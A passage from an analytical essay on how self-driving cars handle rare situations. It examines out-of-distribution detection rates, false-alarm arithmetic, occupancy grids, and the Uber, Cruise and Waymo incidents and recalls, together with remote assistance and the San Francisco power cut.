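|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, small obstacles on the road | 0.04% | Delić and colleagues |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, unfamiliar objects anywhere | 2.0% | Mu and colleagues |
| Fishyscapes, lost cargo and similar obstacles | 0.5% | Mu and colleagues |
| ISSU, Road Obstacle part, after training on a different dataset | 1.7–4.8% | Delić and colleagues |
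| ISSU, Road Anomaly part, after training on a different dataset | 17–20% | Delić and colleagues |
| PANIC | 23% | Delić and colleagues |
| DriveOSS (lidar and cameras) | 33% | Yan and colleagues |
| STU (lidar) | 58% | Nekrasov and colleagues |

A detector that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. The detector UNO achieved the 2.0% in the second row, but its rate was over 92% on the Road Anomaly part of ISSU after training on a different dataset. Training on ISSU's own images lowered that to 3% on one set of test images but left it at 90% on another. Extra sensors have not solved the problem either. Yan and colleagues found no consistent gain from adding cameras to lidar.

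The low figures also come from a narrower task than driving. Shoeb and colleagues note that the obstacle benchmarks count only pixels on the road, and that the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle set contains just 31 different obstacles. These appear 388 times in 327 images, so the set shows little of the ordinary driving in which most false alarms would occur. Pixel rates also can't be converted into alarms per frame, because a rate of 2% could mean a few specks in every image or one entirely wrong image in fifty.

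Whole objects matter more to a planner than pixels, so *OoDIS* (2024) relabels three of the older image sets by object. On road obstacles, the method of Delić and colleagues had an average precision of 95.5% for pixels but 41.7% for objects, partly because the object score also requires accurate outlines. Their method takes 7.7 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres. Other detectors are much faster, and the best one on DriveOSS takes 0.07 seconds.

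In practice an engineer also has to fix the threshold for flagging points in advance. Yan and colleagues set it on one group of scenes and applied it to another. With the best method, only about 1% of the points that were either unfamiliar or flagged were both. This is partly because unfamiliar points are scarce. A typical lidar scan in Nekrasov and colleagues' data has around 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to an unfamiliar object.

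### Why most alarms are false

The same scarcity affects whole frames. Suppose one frame in 100,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames but also flags 5% of ordinary ones. Ten million frames then include 100 unfamiliar ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags about 500,000 ordinary frames, so only about one alarm in 5,000 is real. At ten frames a second, the robot gets about 1,800 false alarms an hour, while an unfamiliar frame turns up on average once in nearly three hours. In general,

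share of alarms that are real = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of unfamiliar frames, d the share of them that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate on ordinary frames.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Real alarms if 1 frame in 100,000 is unfamiliar | Real alarms if 3 in 10,000 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 9% | 74% |
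| 0.001% | 0.36 | 49% | 97% |

The last column uses the share of unusual driving in Waymo's logs, about 0.03%. Many of those scenes probably look familiar to a well-trained model, so the true rate of unfamiliar frames may be lower. If the true rate is closer to the last column's than to the previous column's, a detector with a 0.01% false-alarm rate would already be useful. But *Drive the Thoughts* uses a false-alarm rate of 5% for its autoencoder, and the monitor built by Adejumo and colleagues had a rate of 12%.

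The harm from a false alarm depends on how the robot responds. Lifting off the accelerator 3.6 times an hour would hardly bother a passenger, but stopping in traffic that often would make the service unusable and might cause collisions.

### Combining frames over time

A real obstacle normally stays in view for more than one frame, so a robot can wait for several alarms before it reacts. Suppose it reacted only when at least four of the last five frames raised an alarm, and errors in different frames were independent. With 5% false alarms per frame, five ordinary frames would trigger a reaction about 0.003% of the time, or roughly one false reaction an hour instead of 1,800. The chance of catching a real obstacle would rise from 95% in a single frame to 98% in a given group of five.

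But errors in neighbouring frames are not independent. If a mural of a tiger triggers a false alarm in one frame, it will probably do so in the next 20. In the worst case, 1,800 false alarms an hour would come from 90 such sights of two seconds each, and the four-out-of-five rule would remove none of them. The real gain lies somewhere between this case and that of independent errors. *Drive the Thoughts* averages scores over five frames, or 0.4 seconds, which removes brief errors but not those caused by murals. DriveOSS and STU tested detectors on single scans, so their results do not measure the gain.

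Waiting longer helps more because the robot moves and sees the object from closer and at a new angle. But a car at 50 km/h loses 14 metres of room to brake for every second it waits.

### Avoiding an object without naming it

The best counterargument is that a robot can avoid an object without identifying it. Lidar sends out a laser pulse and times its return. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away, whatever it is. Radar does the same with radio waves, and the shift in their frequency also shows how fast the object is approaching. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) calls lidar promising for unfamiliar objects because it captures detailed shapes and works in varying light.

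An occupancy grid collects these measurements. Software divides the space around the robot into cells, perhaps 10 or 20 centimetres wide, and stores the odds that each one is occupied. A pulse that returns from a cell raises its odds, and a pulse that passes through lowers them. If a cell starts at even odds and each return multiplies them by four, three returns bring the odds to 64 to 1, or a probability of 98%. The planner keeps the robot out of cells that are very likely occupied, and can treat cells that no pulse has reached as unknown. A mattress fills cells just as a car does, and so would the chair that the STU model took for a vehicle. A car that braked for the supposed stationary vehicle would also avoid hitting the chair.

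This covers a good part of the danger, since much road debris is solid enough to reflect a laser. Nekrasov and colleagues cite an American estimate that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014. Cameras allow a similar approach, in which a network learns what road looks like and treats everything else on it as an obstacle. Shoeb and colleagues consider it an open question whether this works better than detecting unfamiliar objects directly.

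Small objects are harder to detect, especially at a distance. Nekrasov and colleagues found that programs which separate the ground from the things standing on it are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. If neighbouring laser beams are a third of a degree apart, the gap between them is 6 centimetres at 10 metres but 29 centimetres at 50 metres, so a low plank at that distance may lie entirely between two beams.

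### Where shape and distance are not enough

The grid records whether something is there, but sometimes the right response depends on what it is. A plastic bag drifting across a motorway fills cells in the grid just as a solid object would, and a car that brakes hard for it may be hit from behind. A flooded underpass has the opposite effect, because still water is flat and can reflect a laser beam away from the sensor. The grid then shows either clear ground or no reading, and neither shows whether the water is 2 centimetres deep or 50.

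A fire hose across a street is only a few centimetres high, so the software may remove it along with the ground. Even if the hose stays in the grid, it appears low enough for a car to drive over, and doing so could cut off the water to a fire crew. Indoors, a service robot that relies on lidar may treat a closed glass door as an open passage, because most laser light passes straight through clean glass. Ultrasonic sensors can detect the door because sound bounces off glass.

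People are the hardest case, because a grid can show that something the size of a person is standing at the kerb, and successive scans can show that it is not moving, but neither can show whether the person is waiting for a bus or about to run after a ball. Shoeb and colleagues note that animals, similarly, call for a different response from lost cargo, and that researchers have done little work on how an unknown object might behave. Ed Olson, the head of the driverless-car company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that general-purpose vision software copes fairly well with strange sights, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, but he considers cases that require reasoning about human behaviour harder.

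## Rare combinations of familiar things

A scene can be rare because it contains something unusual, such as a disco ball carried by a pedestrian, or because it combines familiar things in an unusual way. A child, a parked van, low sun and a wet road are all familiar, but a robot's training data may never include all four together. Such combinations matter to the first premise because a few common things can combine to produce a very large number of rare cases.

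### How combinations multiply

Suppose that a street scene can have any of 20 features, such as rain, low sun, a double-parked van or a person with a pram. Each appears in 5% of scenes, independently of the others. Four given features then appear together with probability 0.05⁴, or in one scene in 160,000. But there are 4,845 ways to choose four features from 20. The probability that a scene has at least four of them, whichever they are, is

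1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20 − k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from 20. This comes to about 1.6%, or one scene in 63.

| Features together | Possible combinations | Average appearances of each in 10,000 scenes | Combinations absent from 10,000 scenes | Scenes with at least this many features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 500 | 0% | 64% |
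| 2 | 190 | 25 | 0% | 26% |
| 3 | 1,140 | 1.25 | 29% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 4,845 | 0.06 | 94% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 15,504 | 0.003 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

A developer with 10,000 recorded scenes has about 500 examples of each feature but none of 94% of the four-feature combinations. The total probability of these combinations is known and is not small. Wentworth's count of interacting subsystems, by contrast, gave only a number of possible failures, so a commenter could reply that those failures might hardly ever happen.

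The total is known only because the example assumes that features are independent, but real features depend on one another. People carry umbrellas when it rains, for example, and children are often near school buses. A few common combinations therefore account for much of the probability, and the data are likely to contain them. Combinations that break the usual pattern are even rarer than the table indicates. The choice of 20 features is also arbitrary, and a longer list would give more combinations from the same streets.

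### Whether learning the parts is enough

A model that has learned the parts may not need to see each combination. The 20 features allow about a million different scenes, but a robot could cope with all of them after 20 lessons if each feature always called for the same adjustment. Suppose that the right reduction in speed is a simple sum,

reduction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

where xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The model has to learn only the 20 weights, and it has about 500 examples for each. A foursome that never appeared in the data is then no harder than any other scene.

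The sum fails when features interact, meaning that one changes the right response to another. If every pair could interact, the model would have 190 more weights to learn, with about 25 examples for each. Interactions among three features would add 1,140 weights with about one example each, and most interactions among four would have no example. A neural network does not learn a table of weights like this, and it may already have learned some interactions in pretraining. Still, the example shows that the difficulty depends on how many features must occur together before the right response changes, and on how often that happens.

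A detector that has learned the parts of a scene can often handle a new combination of them, since a pedestrian on a wet road is still a pedestrian. But a model can learn the wrong features. Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. It had apparently never trained on rain or construction zones, where people wear such clothing, and so treated yellow things as road signs. The failure came from an interaction between two familiar features, and training on pictures of people in yellow raincoats would probably fix it.

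Koopman's main example compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign but differ in meaning. In the first, the sign stands on a fixed post and a pedestrian rests a hand on the post. A car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and drive on. In the second, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole. The car should stop and stay there until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". A detector could find the person, pole and sign correctly in both scenes, but a car that applied the first rule to the second scene would drive into the roadworks.

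Other clues can help, such as high-visibility clothing, nearby cones or a map of permanent signs. Any of them may be missing, since the roadworks may be round a corner and the map may be out of date. Similar problems arise on the school run. A crossing guard's paddle means stop only when it is raised, and a child may have a stop sign printed on a backpack.

These examples limit the objection but don't refute it. A driving manual explains hand-held signs in a few lines, and the text used to train a model probably includes many such explanations. There are far fewer rules for signs than scenes in which they apply. But the car also has to see the detail that determines which rule applies, and that detail may occupy only the few pixels where the pole meets the ground.

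### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a Volvo, had an experimental driving system and an operator in the driver's seat. In its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did.

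1. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she had not yet entered the car's lane. The system labelled her a vehicle.
2. The label then changed several times, between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each change, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.
3. The system never labelled her a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".
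4. The system recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before it happened, according to Smart Cities Dive. By then the emergency was beyond what its braking was designed to handle.

The second step caused much of the failure. A few successive position measurements are enough to show that a walking person is crossing the road. If the software discards them whenever her label changes, it has to start again from a single position, which doesn't show direction. It may then assume that an "other" object is standing still, or that a "vehicle" will follow its lane.

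The system's uncertain classification of Herzberg therefore led to an error about where she was going. An occupancy grid would have registered a solid object moving towards the car's lane, however it was labelled. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports that the system tracked her until the crash without ever predicting her path.

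The Uber crash is weak evidence that rare combinations of familiar things defeat learning. A person walking beside a bicycle falls between the labels "pedestrian" and "bicycle", which probably contributed to the classification errors. But people often cross roads away from crossings, and Uber's engineers had left such people out of the design. Discarding an object's past positions was also a design decision, and it would have caused trouble with any object that was hard to label. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That was the company's own assessment, but it suggests that the sensors had supplied enough information in time.

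The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's problem with school buses is more recent and has a longer record. When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, called a stop arm, from its side. In Texas, approaching drivers must stop and remain stopped. Once the bus driver folds the arm back and switches off the lights, other drivers can treat the bus like any other vehicle. To respond correctly, a self-driving car must recognise the bus and also detect whether its lights and stop arm are in use.

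*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

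Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. This feature had been present for some time without causing the problem. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the road.

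If this account is right, the car had detected the bus and begun to wait for it. It failed because an update to a third part of the software brought two sensible instructions into conflict, one to wait for a school bus and the other to get out of its way. This is also a rare combination, but of software features. Recording more school buses would not necessarily have revealed it, because the same scene had been safe under the previous version. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, before the release that caused the failure.

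Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

### Violations after the fix

Most of the known school bus incidents involving Waymo cars happened in Austin, Texas. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo dated 24 November, Topka (2025) mentioned 19 that the city's school district had documented. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

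The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo disagreed. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed its November update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Stopping during those hours would have removed the problem by narrowing the operational design domain, but it would have kept the cars off the road for much of the working day.

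The district's lawyers argued that the software updates were not working, because five violations had occurred after a letter from Waymo dated 5 November. That evidence is weak, because the roll-out began that day and took almost two weeks, and some of the cars involved may still have had the old software. Later violations are stronger evidence. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations in total, the latest on 12 January, eight weeks after the roll-out ended.

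The district also tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses, which is the failed retraining that Koopman cites from a March 2026 report in Wired. If the cars already recognised the buses but then chose the wrong action, more recordings of buses would not have addressed the fault. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that Waymo and the district were testing how the lights on stop arms flash, so the company evidently still thought recognition might be part of the problem.

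On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall has fixed the defect. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts that at nearly three quarters of the cars Waymo owns. NHTSA found that most of the incidents from its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency has not concluded that the fix failed, but will examine whether it was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

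Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential. The public figures alone do not show that most incidents came after the fix, because 19 of the 24 violations Austin had counted by mid-January were already on record in late November. NHTSA must therefore be counting a different set of incidents, perhaps including later ones or some from other cities. News stories in November 2026 still gave Austin's total as 19, a year-old figure.

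In reply to the query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Schools were closed for the summer during part of that time, but by November 2026 the autumn term had been running for more than two months. The previous autumn, the cars received 12 citations in seven weeks. If the district was still watching as closely, the drop suggests a real improvement. Citations depend on somebody recording the violation, and Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's reports come mainly from cameras mounted on its buses, while Atlanta's depend on onlookers who happen to catch a violation.

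### Comparing the cars with human drivers

School Bus Fleet reports thousands of violations in Austin in the 2025–26 school year for passing stopped school buses, the vast majority by human drivers. There are also far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so comparing their safety requires rates rather than counts. Suppose people committed 5,000 violations in a year and Waymo's cars committed 24. The rates would be equal if Waymo's cars made up about 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. If they made up 0.05%, their rate would be about ten times the human rate.

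Koopman's rough calculation put Waymo's record at perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers is about its software after the November update, so the two claims partly cover different periods. Checking either claim requires knowing how many times the cars met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

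A rate also doesn't show how violations repeat. Koopman mentions that only 2% of human drivers caught by Austin's cameras are caught again. Each ticket reaches one driver, who usually learns from it. Waymo's cars share their software, so a ticket for one car changes nothing until the company updates them all, but a successful update corrects thousands of cars within days.

### How rare a stopped bus is

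Stopped school buses are a daily sight for people who live on their routes, but they are rare per mile of driving. Waymo's fleet drove two million miles a week, or about 14 million miles in the seven weeks when it received the 12 citations. That is one citation per 1.2 million miles, close to the one unsafe surprise per million miles that Koopman assumed for his two imaginary worlds. A company that judged its cars by their average behaviour over a few hundred thousand miles could easily have missed the problem.

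School buses, though, are poor evidence for a heavy tail by the test applied earlier to snow. A district's buses make many stops every school day, so a company could record thousands of them in a term. The particular circumstances may be rare, such as a car approaching from a side street or a line of other drivers ignoring the stop arm. Nobody has published figures on how often such circumstances occur or whether they made the violations more likely.

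The case is more directly relevant to repair. To an onlooker, every violation looks the same, since each time a car passes a bus with its stop arm out. Waymo's fix addressed one cause of this behaviour, and at least one later violation seems to have had another. Sorting the violations by what onlookers see would give one recurring kind of failure, while sorting them by cause might give several, some seen only once. The causes matter for predicting what a repair will achieve, but they are much harder to establish than the behaviour.

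Koopman suspects end-to-end learning, which he would expect to struggle with rare situations that have their own driving rules, but he adds that the root cause is unknown. His account and Waymo's could both be true, since a learned predictor that misjudged what a stopped bus would do next could have triggered the conflict that Waymo describes. The recall report does not specify whether the changed predictor was learned.

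### The remote agent's answer

The best-documented violation happened on 12 January 2026, about two months after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two lanes each way and a turning lane. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was light and the weather was clear.

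An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, a service through which people elsewhere advise the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane next to it. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus, five were ordinary passenger cars.

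School Bus Fleet's headline attributed the incident to human error, and the agent's answer was plainly wrong. But the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and other factors may have contributed. The car may have queried the agent because its perception model had low confidence that the lights and arms were active, even in good light and from a standstill. If so, the agent failed to correct a weakness in perception. Alternatively, Waymo may have programmed its cars to request confirmation even when the model's confidence was fairly high, in which case the agent overrode a correct assessment. NHTSA had asked Waymo in December 2025 how a car or a remote agent decides that the car may proceed past a stopped bus.

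## Stopping safely or asking a person

The Waymo car in Austin stopped for the school bus and asked a person what to do, which is how many engineers would want a robot to behave when it is uncertain. One objection to the whole argument is that fallbacks like these spare a robot from having to handle every rare case, as long as it can detect that it is in trouble and then stop or get advice. The argument's fifth premise is that fallbacks leave some failures uncovered. Robotaxi incidents since 2023 support this premise, but companies publish too little to show how often fallbacks fail.

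### What the two fallbacks involve

A minimal risk condition is the state a driverless vehicle brings itself to when it cannot or should not continue its trip, usually a stop at the side of the road. The name is misleading because the stop need not be the least risky option. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the standard vocabulary for driving automation requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

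In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a vehicle information or advice while the vehicle's own software keeps driving. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can advise a lorry but can't steer, brake or accelerate it. Waymo's reply describes tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car's software can reject a suggestion or delay acting on it, for instance if a cyclist is about to enter the path. Markey's office collected further answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

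| Company | What a remote agent can do | One-way delay of the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Median 0.15 s from the US, 0.25 s from abroad |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those the vehicle proposes | 0.10–0.14 s, at worst 0.5 s |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | At worst 0.33 s |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
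| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive the car at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |

Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

Aurora says its lorries stay safe even if no remote assistant answers, because they can pull off the road by themselves. Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without remote assistants. Both can be right, because a vehicle may be able to stop without help but need help to get going again. The danger while it waits depends on where it has stopped.

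### Four things that have to go right

Koopman lists four conditions for remote assistance to work.

1. The robot knows when to ask for help.
2. The person understands the scene.
3. The person has the time and the means to resolve the problem.
4. The person answers correctly.

If each of the four conditions held in 95% of the cases that need help, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 81% of those cases (0.95⁴). At least one would fail in the other 19%, though not all of those failures would end in harm.

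Deciding when a robot should ask a person for help is hard because its model can be confident and wrong, like the one that labelled a mattress "car". A robot may also detect a danger and still fail to stop. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and went on. The Next Web (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, and reports no injuries. NHTSA (2026) warned that driving into a flooded road can cause a loss of control, and the resulting recall covered 3,791 driving systems.

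Slowing down is often reasonable when a car is unsure what lies ahead, but deep water is impassable even at low speed. As interim measures, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, which keeps cars away from floods and reduces the need to judge water depth.

A live picture may not be enough to understand the scene. Koopman's examples include a pedestrian lying on the ground, who may have tripped or been hit by the car, and a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back. An agent who joins after the event needs a recording of what led up to it and time to watch it.

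Koopman estimates that a remote agent may take tens of seconds to understand a complex scene. Waymo says an answer to a request takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Most of that must be the agent's thinking time, since the connection adds well under a second. At 50 km/h a car travels 3.5 metres in a quarter of a second and almost 70 metres in five seconds. Remote assistance therefore suits a car that has stopped or can wait, and Waymo says it does not use it to avoid collisions. The agent may also be unable to help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told city supervisors that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car.

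Wrong answers are hard to catch, as the agent's "No" about the Austin school bus showed. All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. A car can check a suggested path for cyclists, but if it requests help because its model can't reliably tell whether a traffic light is red, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

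None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles get help, so nobody outside them can calculate a failure rate. Waymo told Markey that its software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers, and may ask for help even when it could confidently proceed. A high number of requests would therefore not prove that the cars depend heavily on people.

### The Cruise crash

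On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran her over, then dragged her while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. The human driver fled. Koopman assembled this sequence from reports by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise had commissioned to investigate.

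| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The other car hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| 0.8 s before | She enters the robotaxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead; immediate braking would have avoided her |
| 0.3 s before | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h and registers a side impact |
| 0.2 s after | Its front wheel runs over her |
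| 1.8 s after | It stops, and a twentieth of a second later starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote agents connect while it is moving |
| 5.8 s after | The software reacts to a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 s after | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found in the software's record of the collision: where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was. Pulling out of traffic might have been sensible after a side impact, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

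Both stops, by contrast, came from signals that did not identify her. The car braked just before the impact because it detected occupied space ahead, much as a car with an occupancy grid would. It made the final stop because a wheel was slipping, and might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres. The car could stop using these crude signals but could not determine from them whether it was safe to move again.

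The crash supports a limited version of the claim that a safe stop depends on perception. Staying put after any collision would have required the car only to detect the collision, which it did, while pulling over safely required it to identify what it had hit and locate that person. Cruise's explanation for the subsequent recall of 950 vehicles, quoted by NHTSA, was that the software could make a car pull over when it should have remained stationary.

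Staying put has its own risks, such as a second collision on a motorway, so no fixed rule suits every crash. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic encouraged the company to make them move off quickly. He recommends that cars wait briefly for a remote agent after any collision. Cruise's agents connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had not waited for them. Waymo told Markey in 2026 that its cars pull over when they detect a collision, with or without an agent's confirmation. How safe that is depends on how reliably the cars can detect a person underneath them.

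### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car might also request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. During this outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

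City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some must have stalled more than once. Some accounts mistakenly reported the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

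The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars. A city 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. A California law passed in 2024 requires companies to connect first responders who call such hotlines to a human operator within 30 seconds, but the requirement did not apply until July 2026.

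The cars evidently recognised dark signals and had a suitable rule for them, so perception does not seem to have been the main problem. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", in which the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. The power cut is therefore evidence for the fifth premise but not for the claim that models learn rare cases badly.

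### When many robots need help at once

A power cut is a correlated rare event, meaning that it seldom happens to any one car but affects many cars together when it does. Suppose that each of n cars needs help at a given moment with probability p, and that ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the number needing help is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 cars and p at 0.5%, an average of five need help. If cars need help independently of one another, the standard deviation is about two cars. A correlation of only 0.01 between each pair of cars raises it to more than seven. A correlation that weak would be almost impossible to notice by watching two cars, but it matters a great deal when deciding how many agents to employ.

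A hypothetical company runs 1,000 cars and employs ten agents to answer their requests for help. On an ordinary evening, each car requests help at random times, on average once every two hours, and an answer takes an agent 36 seconds on average. At that rate, an average of five agents are busy, and about 96% of requests reach a free agent immediately.

Suppose the power fails in a district with 300 of the cars, and each of them requests help after every four minutes of driving. Answering them all promptly, along with the cars elsewhere, would take nearly 50 agents. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once the wait reaches about 21 minutes. By then about 360 cars are standing still, including about 110 in districts that still have power, because all districts share the same agents.

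| Situation | Requests per hour if nobody waited | Agents needed to keep pace | Average wait with ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 500 | 5 | 0.3 seconds |
| Power cut | 4,850 | 49 | 21 minutes |
| Power cut, affected cars ask a tenth as often | 800 | 8 | 7 seconds |

Doubling the staff to 20 would still leave a wait of about six minutes. Making the cars ask less often works much better, and this is roughly what Waymo did. It gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. It also revised its emergency procedures and told the supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. Cars that ask less often make more decisions without a person checking them. This may be a good trade at dark signals, given the 7,000 successful crossings, but those crossings don't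 show that asking less often would be safe when a car is unsure about something else.

A real emergency can be worse than the example suggests, because one event can produce several kinds of rare case together. The same power cut disrupted mobile networks, and a car with no connection can't get advice however many agents are on duty. Waymo's cars can pull over without a connection, but only if they can find a place. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have had to free several cars in a particular order. Police were also directing traffic by hand at some junctions. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

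Waymo has fewer agents per car than the invented company. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. If the number of agents had stayed the same while the fleet grew to 4,488, each would have had 64 vehicles by November. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling, so more vehicles per agent need not mean slower answers on ordinary days. Adding agents within minutes is difficult, although Waymo's product director told the supervisors that the company can add them to meet demand.

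A company can also reduce demand on its agents by taking vehicles out of service. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. During the power cut, Waymo eventually paused its San Francisco service, told its cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves. Taking cars out of service prevents a backlog only if the company does it before many cars are stuck.

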